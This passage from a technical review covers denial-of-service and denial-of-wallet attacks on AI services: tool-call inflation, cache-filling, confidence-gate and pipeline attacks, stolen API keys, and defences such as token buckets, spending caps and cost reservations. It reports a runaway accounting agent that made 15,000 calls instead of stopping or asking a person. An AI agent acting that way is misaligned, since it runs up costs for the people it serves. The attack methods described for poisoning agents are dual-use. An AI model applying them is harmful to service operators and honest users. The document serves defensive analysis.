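| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98% → 96% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 95% → 81% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, ToolBench | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95% → 83% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90% → 84% |

The factor of 658 measures the increase in output tokens, although the abstract describes it as an increase in cost per query. As with OverThink, the factors vary mostly because output length without the attack varies. Seed-32B, for example, has the smallest factor in the table but the largest output under attack.

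Counting only output tokens also leaves out the earlier calls that the model processes again as input at each step. If an agent makes six tool calls that each contain 12,000 tokens and then writes a short answer, it outputs about 72,000 tokens. Unless the service caches the earlier calls, the model also has to process a total of roughly 252,000 input tokens from them.

A limit on each answer does not prevent this, because it applies separately to every model call. With a limit of $M$ tokens per call, $n$ calls can produce up to $nM$ tokens. Zhou and colleagues set $M$ to 16,384, so six tool calls allow 98,304 tokens, more than the average attacked session used on any model. In the same set-up, OverThink run as a single-turn attack averaged 369 to 13,053 tokens, within the limit for one answer. Lowering $M$ to 4,096 would cap six calls at 24,576 tokens, but an attacker could try to trigger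 more calls, and honest users would lose long answers. A limit on the whole session bounds the total regardless of the number of calls.

The long sessions also fill the shared KV cache. Peak use rose from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%, with Mistral Large on ToolBench going from 0.4% to 73.9%. A legitimate job running on the same machine processed about half as many tokens per second as before. These percentages are for 25 simultaneous queries on eight H200 GPUs, and a larger installation would have more room in its cache.

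In the papers that introduced ReasoningBomb, OverThink and the tool-description attack, the detectors tested against each attack missed most of its inputs, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests some detectors often caught OverThink.

### Commercial services and laboratory set-ups

The evidence from commercial services consists mainly of token counts. Liu and colleagues tested three commercial models with their 256-token version:

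| Model | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 2.6× |
| Gemini 3 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 1.9× |
| GPT-5 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 3.1× |

Even compared with demanding honest questions, the attack works somewhat better on these three models than on the ten together. But it isn't always the strongest attack. The older AutoDoS reached 32,285 tokens on Claude 4.5, using prompts of about 5,200 tokens. Wang and colleagues accessed all four of their models through commercial interfaces.

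Kumar and colleagues also used commercial models, and they tested the actual Codex and Claude Code products. But they themselves put the decoys into the retrieved text and the test projects. A real attacker would also need the application to find and choose the poisoned page, or a developer to install the poisoned file. The token counts don't include attempts that fail at that stage.

The tool-description results come entirely from laboratory tests. For safety, Zhou and colleagues used a modified version of the open-source Qwen-Agent software with preset tool results, and each task needed only one tool. They measured energy, KV-cache use and other users' throughput, which an outsider would find hard to measure on a commercial service because customers see tokens, response times and prices but not the provider's GPUs. A production agent might also limit tool calls or ask the user before continuing,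 and either would shorten sessions like the ones they measured.

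## How expensive requests become a service failure

Whether a computationally heavy request causes an outage depends on the system around it, especially on how much spare capacity that system has. An attack that multiplies one request's tokens a hundredfold may not delay other customers at all, while one that only doubles the work on a shared machine can make honest users wait more than a second for answers that normally take a fraction of a second.

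### When a slow step misses a deadline

Suppose a request passes through several steps in turn, and one of them normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time. If an attack makes that step $A$ times as slow and leaves the others alone, the whole request takes

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A-1)$$

times as long. With $f = 0.2$ and $A = 10$, the total is 2.8 times the normal time. A request that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take 280, because the attacked step grows from 20 to 200 milliseconds and the rest still takes 80.

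In their survey, Gu and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the slowdown needed to miss a deadline. If $T$ is the normal time and $D$ the deadline, the attack succeeds only when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

With $f = 0.2$ and a deadline at twice the normal time, $A$ has to exceed 6 to make the request late. If the software limits the slowdown to fivefold, no input can make that request late. For a step that takes 90% of the normal time, a slowdown of just over 2.1 times is enough.

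The dilution can be large. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on object tracking that slowed the tracking step about 454-fold but the whole camera pipeline only 28-fold, which fits the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's time. The formula assumes that the steps run one after another. A step that runs alongside a longer one adds no delay until it becomes the longer of the two.

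### Queues close to capacity

The formula also ignores time spent waiting behind other people's requests. The simplest queueing model has one server, jobs that arrive at random, and processing times that vary at random around an average. If the server can finish $\mu$ jobs a second and $\lambda$ arrive, the mean time from arrival to completion is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

For a server that can finish 100 jobs a second:

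| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 ms |
| 45 | 18 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms |
| 99 | 1,000 ms |

Each job needs 10 milliseconds of processing on average, and the rest of its response time is spent waiting. Doubling arrivals from 20 to 40 a second adds about 4 milliseconds to the average response time, while doubling them from 45 to 90 adds about 82. Above 100 arrivals a second, the queue grows until the overload ends or the server starts rejecting jobs.

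An attacker can have the same effect without sending more requests. If 45 jobs still arrive each second but each needs twice the processing, the server can finish only 50 a second, and the mean response time rises from 18 to 200 milliseconds.

### GateDrain and the shared cloud model

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to systems that split image recognition between a small model on a device and a large one in the cloud. The device answers when its model is confident and otherwise sends the image to the cloud. The DeepSloth attack exploited a similar arrangement to delay the attacked images themselves, whereas GateDrain delays other people's images, because all images sent to the cloud wait in the same queue.

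The device measures confidence as the gap between its two highest class probabilities. In the tested system, it keeps an image if the gap is above 0.72. An image with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 has a gap of 0.80 and stays on the device. If the attacker changes the pixels so that the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.35, the gap falls to 0.20 and the image goes to the cloud, even though the most probable class is still the same.

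A white-box attacker who changed pixel values by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, or 2.16 times the demand. Even changes of 1 sent nearly every image there, while random noise of that size had almost no effect. An attacker who could see only whether each image went to the cloud, and who tried up to 30 altered versions of each, raised the share to 88.5%. Changes computed on a different model raised it to 69.4%.

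An attacker who can choose which images to send has an easier option. Almost half of the ordinary images in the test collection go to the cloud without being altered, so the attacker can send those. Altering pixels matters when the attacker has to use a particular image.

To measure the effect on honest users, Gu and colleagues timed the cloud model on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and used those times in a simulated queue. The GPU took 27.4 milliseconds per image, so it could process about 36.5 images a second. Clients sent 50 requests a second. Without an attack, about 23 of them went to the cloud, using 63% of its capacity. When attackers controlled half of the requests, all 25 of theirs went to the cloud along with 11.5 honest ones, which took up almost exactly all of its capacity.

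The table shows the 99th-percentile latency of honest requests in the cloud, the time within which 99% of them finish.

| How requests arrive | No attack | Attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.5× |
| At regular intervals, all clients together | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26× |
| At regular intervals, clients at different moments | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8× |
| In bursts of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.4× |

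The latency under attack is nearly the same in every row, and the factor varies because the normal latency does. The similar values probably reflect the size of the queue, which had room for 64 requests. At 27.4 milliseconds each, a full queue takes about 1.75 seconds to clear. With more attackers, the latency hardly rose further, and the cloud turned requests away instead.

Spare capacity made the attack much weaker. The 99th-percentile latency rose 2.7-fold at a total of 40 requests a second, but only 1.6-fold at 30. The simulation left out network delays and used a single GPU that processed one image at a time, whereas a real service might batch images or add machines. The percentiles cover only requests that the cloud accepted, so they exclude the more than half of honest requests that the device still answered itself, in about 1.3 milliseconds.

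### How language-model servers share a GPU

A language-model server processes requests in batches because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, and a single reading can serve a whole batch. If the server keeps the same batch until every answer is finished, one 16,000-token answer delays everyone waiting for the next batch. Modern servers avoid this with continuous batching, which replaces finished requests with waiting ones after each step. If the batch has 16 places, an endless answer occupies one of them, and short requests keep passing through the other 15.

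This protects honest users surprisingly well from the long-output attacks described earlier. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source server, with 16 places in the batch. LoopLLM prompts, which trap a model in repetition, made up 50 to 75% of the requests. Honest users' time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, rose by less than 6%. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, or roughly 7%.

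But the requests in a batch also share the KV cache. If each of a model's 36 layers stores a key and a value, both made up of eight sets of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, the cache needs

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \approx 147{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

per token. If the GPU has 25 GB left for the cache, it can hold about 170,000 tokens. That is enough for about 340 requests of 500 tokens each, but for only ten of 16,000. A small number of long answers can therefore fill the memory while the batch still has free places.

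### Filling the cache

Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack exploits this limit. In the first phase, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until the cache is almost full. By default, vLLM admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, it holds up every request behind it, including short ones that would fit, a problem called head-of-line blocking.

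In the second phase, the attacker adds small requests to keep the cache at its limit. Answers already in progress need more room with every token. When no room is left, the server preempts the request it admitted most recently, stopping it and freeing its memory. To resume that request, the server has to recompute the lost keys and values or copy them back from the computer's main memory. A few extra tokens from the attacker can therefore make the server redo the work for a conversation thousands of tokens long.

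An attacker with only customer access can't see how full the cache is, but can estimate it from the gaps between tokens. At each step the GPU reads the cached text of every active request, so the gaps lengthen for everybody as the cache fills. The attacker uses this estimate to decide when to send long requests, send short ones or pause, since the server might otherwise preempt the attacker's own requests.

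The main tests used vLLM with its default settings on one NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory. The table shows honest users' mean time to first token in seconds. Fill and Squeeze can use either plain requests for long answers or prompts from ExtendAttack, an earlier attack that prolongs reasoning.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
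|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues' introduction reports an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times in the time to first token, worded as a comparison with existing attacks. Their abstract reports a slowdown of 75 to 742 times compared with no attack, which matches the comparison with plain requests on Qwen and Gemma. The table shows a smaller improvement over earlier attacks than the introduction does. Compared with the stronger of the two earlier attacks on each model, the best version of Fill and Squeeze lengthened the wait 20-fold on Qwen, 10-fold on Gemma and 1.2-fold on DeepSeek.

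The table also shows that ExtendAttack alone made DeepSeek's users wait more than 160 times as long as normal, which weakens the claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. Continuous batching protects users only while the cache has room, and enough long answers will fill the cache even if the attacker doesn't time the requests carefully.

With plain requests on Qwen, the mean wait was 11 seconds but the 99th percentile was 400, so a few users waited more than six minutes. On Gemma, the mean was 98 seconds and the 99th percentile was 168, which suggests that long waits were common.

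The version with ExtendAttack prompts cost only $0.42 to $0.86 in tokens per run at the assumed prices, and the attacker could save about 40% by attacking at busy times, when other customers had already filled much of the cache. But the attacker also needs a similar server to learn how token gaps relate to memory use. At the same attack strength, spreading the model over four GPUs greatly reduced the delay, and eight GPUs gave the server so much cache that the attack no longer worked. Letting small requests skip ahead would also avoid most of the head-of-line blocking.

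### Chains of models

Many applications pass data from one model to another, so extra output from the first becomes extra work for the next. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on such chains. In one example, a detector finds people and cars in traffic images. Each person's image goes to a face-recognition model that needs about 10 billion arithmetic operations, and each car's image goes to a licence-plate reader that needs about 332 billion. Each imaginary car that an attacker makes the detector report therefore wastes about 32 times as much arithmetic as each imaginary person does.

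AESOP estimates which route through the chain can waste the most computation, then alters the image to send work down that route. Across five chains, it multiplied operations by 329 to 2,407, while attacks aimed only at the detector multiplied them by at most 117. A route with fewer operations can still be slower. In one traffic test, imaginary cars multiplied operations by 983 and latency by 87, while imaginary people multiplied operations by only 336 but latency by 305, because the GPU handled many small jobs less efficiently.

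These factors should be treated with caution because the five chains used untrained models. They show how work can spread through a design, but not how often a working detector would make such mistakes. Two of the chains end in a large language model that receives a summary of limited size, and the attack slowed these much less. In the smart-home chain, operations rose 870-fold but latency only doubled, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. Li and colleagues conclude that the computing bill would grow by two to three orders of magnitude with little visible delay. However, their count appears to omit the language model. They report 3.25 billion operations for a normal request, but the 70-billion-parameter model they hosted needs roughly 140 billion for a single token, so the whole bill would probably grow far less.

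The better evidence comes from a traffic system that they rebuilt with fully trained models. Ten clean images produced six jobs for the plate reader and took 17 seconds. Ten attacked images produced 9,315 jobs and took 30 minutes, so throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. They then tried safeguards that operators commonly use:

| Safeguard | Images per second | Plate-reader jobs done | Jobs discarded |
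|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Ignore less confident detections | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| The same, with batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Batches of 16, queue of at most 100 | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 (96.7%) |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 (96.4%) |

Ignoring less confident detections helped little because many of the imaginary cars had high confidence scores. Limiting the queue restored up to 69% of normal throughput, but only by discarding about 96% of the jobs.

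Li and colleagues infer that a real traffic system under attack would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. Their test doesn't establish that figure, because every image in it was attacked and nearly all the discarded jobs must have been for imaginary cars. A queue that handles real and imaginary cars alike would still lose real ones whenever it was full, and the loss would depend on when they arrived and how long the queue stayed full.

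An attacker can slow a service by altering only a small fraction of the images it processes. In a separate test without a queue limit, altering one image in a hundred more than doubled the total processing time, from 151 to 314 seconds.

### Measuring the harm

Honest users' latency is a better measure of an outage than the attacker's own slow request. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring it while the attack is running, at the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles. For systems with deadlines, they recommend reporting the increase in the share of missed deadlines. In the GateDrain simulation, the share of honest cloud requests that took longer than 100 milliseconds rose from about 8% to 95%.

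Latency can look acceptable because the service is refusing work. At 60 requests a second, GateDrain's simulated cloud turned away about 16% of honest requests, and those refusals don't appear in the latency figures. Operators therefore also need to measure goodput, the number of useful requests completed per second. In the traffic system, this means counting correctly recorded vehicles. If operators counted only finished images, they would miss any vehicles the limited queue had discarded and could conclude that it had largely solved the problem.

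Recovery time measures the harm that continues after the attacker stops. Suppose an attack raises total traffic to 110 jobs a second for one minute on a server that can finish 100. The server ends the minute with a backlog of about 600 jobs. If normal traffic is 45 jobs a second, the server can clear 55 backlogged jobs a second and catches up in about 11 seconds. If normal traffic is 90, it can clear only 10 a second, and honest users keep waiting for another minute.

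## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

A large cloud provider often has enough machines to answer every request in an attack, so nobody waits in a queue, and the first sign of this denial-of-wallet attack may be the bill. Operators protect themselves mainly by restricting how much each customer can use. A rate limit restricts use per second or minute, a quota restricts total use over a day or month, and a spending cap restricts the total in money.

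### Bills from stolen keys

A program that uses a commercial model sends an API key with every request. The key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to bill, so anyone who copies the key can spend the account holder's money.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314 in charges for Gemini, Google's family of models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* puts the period at 48 hours. According to Techzine, citing The Register, the victim was a startup of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. The startup would normally have spent about $12 in two days, so its hourly spending rose almost 7,000-fold. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* gives the increase as roughly 455-fold because it compares the two days with a whole month. Google replied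 that customers are responsible for securing their own keys. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how criminals now steal and resell access to models as a business. According to Markovic's summary of the findings in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. One thief supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells model access for about $60 a month. That thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to prefer stealing model access to stealing computing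 power for mining cryptocurrency.

These thieves want useful answers for themselves or their customers, so they have no reason to make individual requests wasteful. Their thefts show how quickly a metered account can lose money, but they are not evidence that anyone has used crafted long-output prompts or decoy problems to run up a real customer's bill.

A victim may also fail to notice a theft when somebody else pays. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that thieves stole an API key from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and nobody there noticed the theft for weeks.

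### Bills without an attacker

Ordinary faults can cost as much as theft. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

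*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces the incident to a corrupted empty value that the agent came across while reconciling a financial company's ledger. The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. Tool-call inflation attacks also keep an agent calling tools, but this agent did so without outside influence.

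An ordinary search crawler can also run up costs on a website that calls a model for every page. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, Yue (2026) describes a demonstration site on which Gemini invented new pages and links at each visit. A Google search crawler kept returning to follow the new links. Yue reports a $600 bill, with spending of about $20 a day in July.

The table adds two cases from Wiggers's InfoQ article *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). In one, thieves used keys stolen from an agency to run Claude on Amazon's cloud. In the other, known as the DN42 incident, an agent set up far larger machines than it needed.

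| Case | Cause | Bill | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of the Jet Night supplier | Theft | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 |
| Startup in Mexico | Theft | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,715 |
| Three-person agency | Theft | $14,000 | One day | $583 |
| Accounting agent | Accident | About $50,000 | Under an hour | About $50,000 |
| DN42 agent | Accident | $6,531 | 24 hours | $272 |
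| Demonstration website | Accident | About $20 | One day | $0.83 |

Someone who checks spending once a day would catch the crawler after it had cost $20, but the accounting agent and the Jet Night supplier would have finished long before the check. An automatic limit applies whether a thief, a fault or a crawler is responsible.

### OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a community-maintained list of the ten most critical security risks in applications built on language models. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition widened an earlier entry on denial of service into "unbounded consumption", which includes denial of wallet. The entry rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists it just below data and model poisoning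 and just above misinformation.

The ranking reflects growing concern, but it doesn't count incidents or measure losses. According to SC Media, the entry covers not only resource exhaustion but also model extraction, in which someone sends many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers.

OWASP illustrates the risk with a conversation whose cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100, because the model rereads the accumulated text each turn. If the cost rises steadily, the whole conversation costs about $25, and ten of them cost $250. Each request is small enough to pass a rate limit, so only a session or account limit would cap the total cost.

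### How a token bucket works

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to use the service and have nothing to do with pieces of text, so "permits" is the clearer word. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to $B$ permits and gains $r$ new ones per second. When a request arrives, the software does the following:

1. It works out how many seconds have passed since it last updated the bucket.
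2. It adds the permits earned in that time, and discards any that don't fit.
3. It compares the number of permits in the bucket with the number the request needs.
4. If there are enough, it removes them and lets the request through. Otherwise it refuses the request or makes it wait.

If $b$ is the number of permits in the bucket and $\Delta t$ the time since the last update, the second step is

$$b \leftarrow \min(B,\; b + r\,\Delta t)$$

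A bucket might hold up to ten permits and gain one per second, with each request using one permit. If a customer sends 15 requests at once when the bucket is full, only ten get through. Three seconds later, the customer can send three more. The bucket never holds more than ten permits, even after an hour without requests.

In any period of $t$ seconds, the customer can use at most $B + rt$ permits. A customer with the bucket above can therefore send up to 70 requests in the first minute, although the long-run rate is 60 a minute. The bucket size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits long-run use. A large bucket suits honest customers whose work comes in bursts, such as someone who opens a program and starts several tasks at once, but it also lets an attacker save up permits and use them all at the worst moment for the server.

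### Why counting requests is not enough

A limit of 60 requests a minute restricts spending only if all requests cost about the same. With 500-token answers, a customer at the limit generates 1.8 million tokens an hour, which cost $18 at $10 per million output tokens. With 16,000-token answers, the same customer stays within the limit but generates 57.6 million tokens an hour, which cost $576.

The operator can instead let each request use one permit per output token and refill the bucket at 500 permits a second.

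| Limit | 500-token answers | 16,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests a minute | $18 an hour | $576 an hour |
| 30,000 output tokens a minute | $18 an hour | $18 an hour |
| The same token limit, with 50 accounts | $900 an hour | $900 an hour |

These are long-run rates, and a bucket that starts full with 30,000 permits would add 30 cents to the first hour. The example also leaves out input tokens, which a real limit should count because they account for most of the cost of a long agent session.

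The token limit caps spending at the same level for short and long answers, but it slows honest customers who need long ones. A customer can get about 60 short answers a minute or fewer than two long ones. The bucket must also hold enough permits for the longest answer the service offers. If it held only 10,000, a 16,000-token request would never get through.

A request limit would have reduced the documented losses, but they would still have been large. The accounting agent made about 250 calls a minute at an average of about $3.30 each. Limited to 60 calls a minute, it would still have spent about $12,000 in an hour. The Jet Night supplier's calls cost nearly $2 each, so the same limit would have allowed about $58,000 of spending in eight hours.

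### What else a limit can count

Requests and text tokens are easy to count, but they don't always show how much computation a job uses. A 3D reconstruction is one request and generates no text, even if poisoned photographs make it run twice as long as usual. Operators can also limit the number of jobs a customer runs at once, the GPU time those jobs use, or how much they cost.

| Unit | What the limit restricts | What an attacker can still do |
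|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | How many jobs start | Make each job expensive |
| Text tokens per minute | Reading and writing by the model | Trigger paid tools or other work outside the model |
| Jobs running at once | How many places and how much memory a customer occupies | Keep those places occupied all day |
| GPU-seconds | Computing time of any kind | Exhaust GPU memory within a short run |
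| Money | The bill | Use up the allowance and lock out its owner |

A limit on simultaneous jobs also restricts spending, because a model can generate only so many tokens per second. At 50 tokens a second, one job running without a break generates 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $1.80 at the price above. Ten such jobs would cost $18 an hour. The limit also helps against attacks that fill the KV cache, because it restricts how much memory one customer can hold. But if ten long answers are enough to fill the cache, an attacker can get around a limit of two jobs per account by using five accounts. The limit would also slow down an honest company that processes documents in parallel.

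GPU-seconds are the better unit for training and reconstruction, where token counts don't describe the work, but they don't measure memory use. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the poisoned *hotdog* scene trained for less than half as long as the clean *bicycle* scene but needed far more memory. A GPU-time limit strict enough to stop the poisoned scene would also stop the clean one.

A spending cap is the most direct protection against denial of wallet because a single limit covers the charges for all models, images, text and tools. Service stops when spending reaches the cap, so an expensive attack becomes an interruption. The thief who used the Mexican startup's key ran up charges at $1,715 an hour, and a $500 cap would have stopped the attack after about 17 minutes. The startup would have lost access to Gemini until it replaced the key and raised the cap, which is clearly better than owing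 $82,314. For a hospital or an emergency service, the interruption might be worse than the bill. Giving each function its own key and cap helps, because an attack on one then leaves the others running.

### Reserving the cost before the job

The software can't deduct the exact cost of an answer in advance. If it deducts the cost only afterwards, many requests can start before the first deduction. For example, if an account has $1 left and 100 requests arrive together, every balance check shows $1 and the software starts all of them. Each request could generate 16,000 tokens, which cost 16 cents, so the account could end up owing $15.

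A service can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each request before running it. The software calculates this cost by multiplying the output limit by the price per token and adding the cost of the input. It then checks the balance and subtracts the reservation in a single step, so that it cannot reserve the same money for two requests. When the request finishes, the software charges the actual cost and returns the rest.

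With reservations, only six of the 100 requests start, and together they reserve 96 cents. If each answer is 500 tokens long, it costs half a cent, and the software returns the other 15.5 cents reserved for it. After all six finish, the balance is 97 cents and more requests can start, but total spending can't exceed $1.

This protection lowers throughput for honest customers, because unused reservations tie up their balance. A customer who limits answers to 1,000 tokens would reserve only 1 cent per request, and all 100 requests could start at once. The service therefore has a reason to let customers set the output limit and to choose a modest default.

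The same method works for a reconstruction service. With a 60-minute time limit, the service would reserve 60 GPU-minutes per job. A clean *room* scene takes about 20 minutes to train, so the service would then return about 40 GPU-minutes. The reservation has to match a limit that the software enforces. If a job can run past 60 minutes, or an agent can call a tool with no fixed maximum price, the reservation may be too small.

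Churchill argues for a similar check before every billable action an agent takes. If the next call would exceed the spending limit, the agent stops and a person gets a message. A $500 limit would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds at its average pace.

The security company Forcepoint demonstrated such controls in a simulation of "agent-tool fan-out", a scenario from OWASP's 2026 list. According to SC Media, a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept returning further topics to investigate. The unprotected agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. Another agent had limits on calls and on how deeply it could follow related topics, as well as a "circuit breaker" that stops the run when tasks multiply too quickly. It made one call, at a cost of $0.02.

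The costs in this demonstration depend on settings chosen by Forcepoint, the vendor. It set the price at $0.02 per call and stopped the unprotected agent at 500 calls, for a total of $10. A different stopping point would have given a different ratio. The tool lookup was simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world. Legitimate research normally needs more than one lookup, so a comparison on harmless sources would be more informative, because it could show how often the same limits end such research too early.

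### Alerts and late billing data

A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a chosen amount, and the spending continues until somebody reads the message and acts. A cap stops further use automatically, but it can only be as fast as the data it relies on. If spending continues at a steady rate until the cap takes effect, the final bill is

$$\text{bill} = \text{cap} + \text{spending rate} \times \text{delay}$$

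At the Mexican startup's rate of $1,715 an hour, a $500 cap would result in a bill of about $790 with a ten-minute delay and about $17,650 with a ten-hour delay.

Billing data can take hours to appear. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a customer describes a $14,000 bill for a family tyre shop in Brazil. The customer opened a support case within hours, but the billing data took ten hours to appear. The thief had used a key made for Google Maps, which had gained access to Gemini without warning to its owner.

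The names of these controls can mislead customers. The controls that customers and journalists described in 2026 worked as follows:

- **Google Cloud budgets** send alerts and don't stop spending. A developer in the same thread wrote that Google had no built-in hard limit.
- **A Google spending cap** is meant to stop use, but it can take effect too late. The consultant Jesse Davies had a budget of about $7 and a $1,400 cap, and still received a bill for about $18,400 overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. That is 13 times the cap.
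- **AWS budget actions**, on Amazon's cloud, can automatically block further use. But AWS evaluates them only when it refreshes its budget data. A practitioner whom InfoQ cites calculated that a thief could spend the agency's entire $14,000 before the block took effect.
- **Restrictions on a key** determine which services it can reach. A Maps key restricted to Maps can't call Gemini at all, so this control doesn't depend on billing data.

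The forum post's claim that Google had no hard limit seems to conflict with Davies' $1,400 cap. The two customers may have used different products, or Google may have changed its controls between the incidents. Either way, neither customer had a limit that stopped the spending. An operator can test a cap by setting it to a few dollars on a test account, trying to exceed it and measuring any overspend.

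An alarm on the number of model calls could warn an operator of theft long before an alarm on spending. InfoQ explains that CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, records a call within minutes, while the call's cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A separate alarm for each service also helps, because a jump in model use is harder to notice in a large company's total bill.

Markovic describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Limits in the victim's own application do not apply to this traffic, because a thief with the key sends requests straight to the provider.

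### Attackers with many accounts

A per-account limit doesn't cap an attacker's total use, because the attacker may have several accounts. In the worked example, fifty accounts that each stay within the limit of $18 an hour can together use $900 an hour. If the service bills every account for its tokens, the attacker pays for this use. The problem is more serious for free trials, flat-fee subscriptions and public chatbots, where someone else pays for the additional use.

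Criminals already get around limits by switching accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who continually created and deleted service accounts (identities for programs) inside victims' cloud accounts. Any limit on a single service account started again with each new one. A limit on the victim's whole billing account would have counted the usage of all the service accounts together.

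A per-customer limit doesn't work when the attacker registers as fifty separate customers. Mandiant has seen criminals automate registration and pool their accounts behind a shared gateway. An operator can look for accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual pattern of use, and apply one limit to the whole group. Honest customers can also match these signs. Students at a university may share a network address, and a strict limit on it would make hundreds of them compete for one allowance.

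An operator can also make accounts more expensive to open. If each new account requires a $5 deposit, an attacker who wants fifty accounts must pay $250 in advance. The deposit also discourages people who only want to try the service, and an attacker can pay it with a stolen card.

### Limits on everyone together

A global limit restricts the total work a service accepts, so attackers can't raise it by opening more accounts. But when attackers use up most of the allowance, the service also has to refuse requests from legitimate users.

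The GateDrain attack makes devices send additional images to a shared cloud model. A defence called Bounded Escalation limits how many images go to the cloud during the attack. In the test, a global limit reportedly cut honest users' 99th-percentile latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud refused 52.1% of honest requests from users who hadn't proved their identity, up from 2.8% without the limit.

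Whether the global limit helps depends on how soon users need an answer. If about 95% of honest cloud requests miss a 100-millisecond deadline under attack, as in the GateDrain simulation, only about 49 of the 972 requests accepted without the limit would meet it. With the limit, at least 474 of the 479 accepted would. For users who can wait two seconds, the limit does more harm than good, because nearly all 972 would have been answered in time without it. A device whose request the cloud refuses could still use its own, less confident answer.

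The operator can reduce the loss by dividing a global allowance among accounts instead of accepting requests in order of arrival. For example, suppose a service can generate 300,000 tokens a minute and has 150 honest accounts that each need 1,000, and 50 attacking accounts that each request 30,000. Total demand is 1.65 million tokens, so if every request has the same chance of acceptance, honest users get about 18% of what they need. An equal share would be 1,500 tokens per account, which meets every honest user's need. Redistributing their unused tokens would give each attacking account 3,000.

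The size of an equal share depends on the number of accounts. If the attacker opens 450, each account's share falls to 500 tokens, and honest users get half of what they need. Reserving part of the capacity for customers with a verified identity or a long payment history would protect those customers, but new and anonymous users would have to compete with the attacker for the rest.

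## Limits on the work inside a pipeline

Account limits control how much work each customer can start, but a single accepted request can still overload one stage of the pipeline. Operators can therefore also set limits between stages. An admission cap bounds the work of an expensive stage by limiting the number of items that enter it. An emission cap limits the number of results that leave a stage. This bounds the work of the next stage, but the first stage may already have done all its work by the time the cap applies.

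### How a camera system follows objects

An object detector draws boxes around the people, cars and other objects in an image, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide NMS into four steps:

1. It discards boxes with low confidence.
2. It sorts the remaining boxes by confidence.
3. It calculates how much each pair overlaps, as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
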